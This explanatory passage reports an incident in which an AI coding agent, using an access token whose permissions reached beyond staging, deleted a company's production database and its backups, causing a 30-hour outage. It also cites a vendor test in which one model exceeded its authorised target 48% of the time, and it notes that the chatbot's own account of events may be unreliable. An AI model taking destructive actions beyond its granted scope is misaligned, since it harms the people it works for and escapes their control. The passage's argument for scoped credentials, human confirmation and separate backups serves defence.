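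The volume held the live data and its backups. The deletion took one request and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account, which may be unreliable.

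TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had found an access token whose permissions extended well beyond staging, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation. The request would have failed with a token limited to staging. A confirmation step that only a person could complete would have let someone refuse. Backups in separate storage, out of reach of the agent's credentials, would have made recovery much easier, though they would not have prevented the deletion.

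Newer models may be less likely to take such a step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks without the company's usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is one company's test of its own models, and a restricted token works whichever model is running. An agent fixing the discount bug needs a copy of the code and some invented orders to test it on, so the harness need not give it a password for the shop's real orders.
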